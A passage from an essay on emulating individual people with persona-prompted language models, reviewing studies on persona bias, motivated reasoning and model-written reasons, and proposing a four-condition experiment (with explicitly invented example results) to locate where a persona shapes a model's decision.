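With the same summary, the students did only slightly better than GPT-4, but they did much better after reading the book. Claude 3.5 also had the full text and answered only 64.8% of the whole set of questions correctly. The 2024 models seem to have had more trouble finding what mattered to a character than working out what followed from it.

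GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 95.5% when Xu and colleagues gave it the character's motive, which appears to confirm this, but some of the motives gave away the answer. For example, Valjean's motive included the words "decides to turn himself in to save another innocent person". A fair version would say only that he values honesty and justice, and leave the model to work out what he does.

Accuracy was also markedly higher for books with more than 5,000 online reviews, presumably because the models had read about them, and Xu and colleagues left those books out of the main test. Tests that emulate researchers need the same precaution with famous ones.

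### A profile can make the judgment worse

A persona can also affect a model's decision without bringing it closer to the one the person would make. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) gave models personas that should have had no bearing on the reasoning problems they were solving. When ChatGPT-3.5 played a physically disabled person, it scored 33% lower on average than when it played an able-bodied person. The persona affected the model's answers by introducing a prejudice about disabled people.

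Political personas raise a subtler version of this problem. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already favours. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models and no personas, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, by Dash, Reymond and colleagues, tested eight personas and did find the pattern. According to The AI Report's *Research Reveals Persona-Assigned LLMs Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

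These studies suggest that a persona can change how a model weighs evidence as well as how it talks. For emulation, those changes also need to match the person's own judgment. A real conservative or socialist misjudges particular headlines, and a persona that misjudges different ones adds errors of its own. In the 100-question example, such an emulator would depart from the default model about as often on questions where the person agrees with the model as on questions where the person disagrees.

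The reasons a model writes for a person can be wrong in the same way. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) studied why people would or wouldn't buy a product after reading a description of it. People's own reasons predicted their intentions best. Reasons that a model wrote for them often made the predictions worse, because the model repeated the description's selling points even when the respondent had rejected them. For example, if the description presented a product's naturalness as a benefit, the model tended to treat it as a reason to buy.

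The equivalent with Varga would be a trace in which she admires the elegance of the new theory because the student's message praises it.

### Is prediction enough?

A defender of narrator reasoning can accept much of this and still ask why it matters how a model reaches the right decision. People often predict a friend's choice better by remembering what the friend usually does than by trying to feel what the friend feels. Suchecki and Florès cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding that simple rules applied consistently to a few cues tend to beat holistic judgment. The simulated respondents in their study behave like such a rule, which is why their answers come closer to the typical answer than real people's do.

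The survey predictions give some support for this. Jev, a specialised decision model that takes half a second per answer, was right 37.7% of the time, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking, and it almost certainly makes its predictions without taking on each respondent's persona.

Prediction is enough when the new case resembles the old ones. But if Varga's record doesn't cover the problem, such as whether to trust results from 50 participants who each provided 10,000 measurements, a good narrator would have to work out why she distrusts small samples and whether that reason applies. The narrator would then be doing, in the third person, most of the same reasoning as a model that thinks in character.

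Another reply is that people don't know their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the stockings and none mentioned the position. A profile that relies on what people say about themselves will contain explanations like these. Varga may sincerely believe that she trusts large samples over clever theories, and still judge her friends' small studies leniently. A model that reasoned faithfully from her profile would then judge those studies more strictly than she does.

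This is a good objection to judging an emulation by whether its trace matches the person's stated reasons, but a weaker objection to using those reasons at all. In the product study, stated reasons helped predict what people would buy, although people who have just given a rating may pick reasons to fit it. It is safer to treat a profile as evidence about someone's decisions and to test the emulation against those decisions. Emulator A fails that test whatever the person's real reasons are.

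### A test with four conditions

With an open model, a researcher can control what is in the context at each stage of a response. They can show the model the profile while it writes the trace, while it writes the answer, during both or during neither.

The researcher would first need problems on which a real person disagrees with the default model. The problems should be new, so that no published opinion reveals the person's answers. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating individuals, has a useful procedure for collecting them. It asks people how much they support public surveillance, has them rate the importance of twelve possible reasons, and then presents hypothetical policy changes, such as one that reduces crime but leads to more false arrests. A psychologist could likewise say whether a small study is worth building on, then decide again after learning that it had 10,000 measurements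 per person or that a rival laboratory ran it. The emulator would get the earlier answers as part of the profile and have to predict the later ones.

The next step is to ask the model each question many times without any profile, and to keep, say, 30 problems on which it usually disagrees with the person and 70 on which it usually agrees. The four conditions then run as follows:

1. **Neither.** The model writes the trace and the answer without the profile.
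2. **Trace only.** The profile is in the prompt while the model writes the trace. The researcher then removes it and has the model write the answer from the problem and the trace.
3. **Answer only.** The model writes the trace without the profile, which the researcher adds before the answer.
4. **Both.** The profile stays in the prompt throughout, as in ordinary use.

The table gives invented results for the 30 disagreements, under different assumptions about where the persona matters.

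| Profile shown during | Persona affects only the wording | Persona decides in the trace | Persona decides in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace only | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Answer only | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Both | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The last two columns have the same score in ordinary use, so only the conditions that split the response can distinguish them. In the final column, the answer expresses some of the person's judgment, but the preceding trace doesn't explain how. The 70 agreements also need scoring, to detect an emulator that merely disagrees more often.

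Three things could distort the result. Any profile might disturb the model, as the disabled persona did, so the researcher should repeat the test with another person's profile and see whether it works just as well. A model that gets the profile late might also start reasoning again in its answer. Asking for the decision in the first word would limit this. The "neither" condition needs fresh responses, because the earlier ones determined which problems counted as disagreements, and reusing them would make the default model look more consistent than it is.

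The four conditions don't separate a narrator from a model that thinks in character, because either could produce the results in the middle column. To tell them apart, the researcher could run the trace-only condition twice, asking once for the person's own thoughts and once for notes on what the person would decide. If the notes led to equally good answers on the problems furthest from the person's record, someone who wanted only the decision would have no reason to ask the model to think in character.
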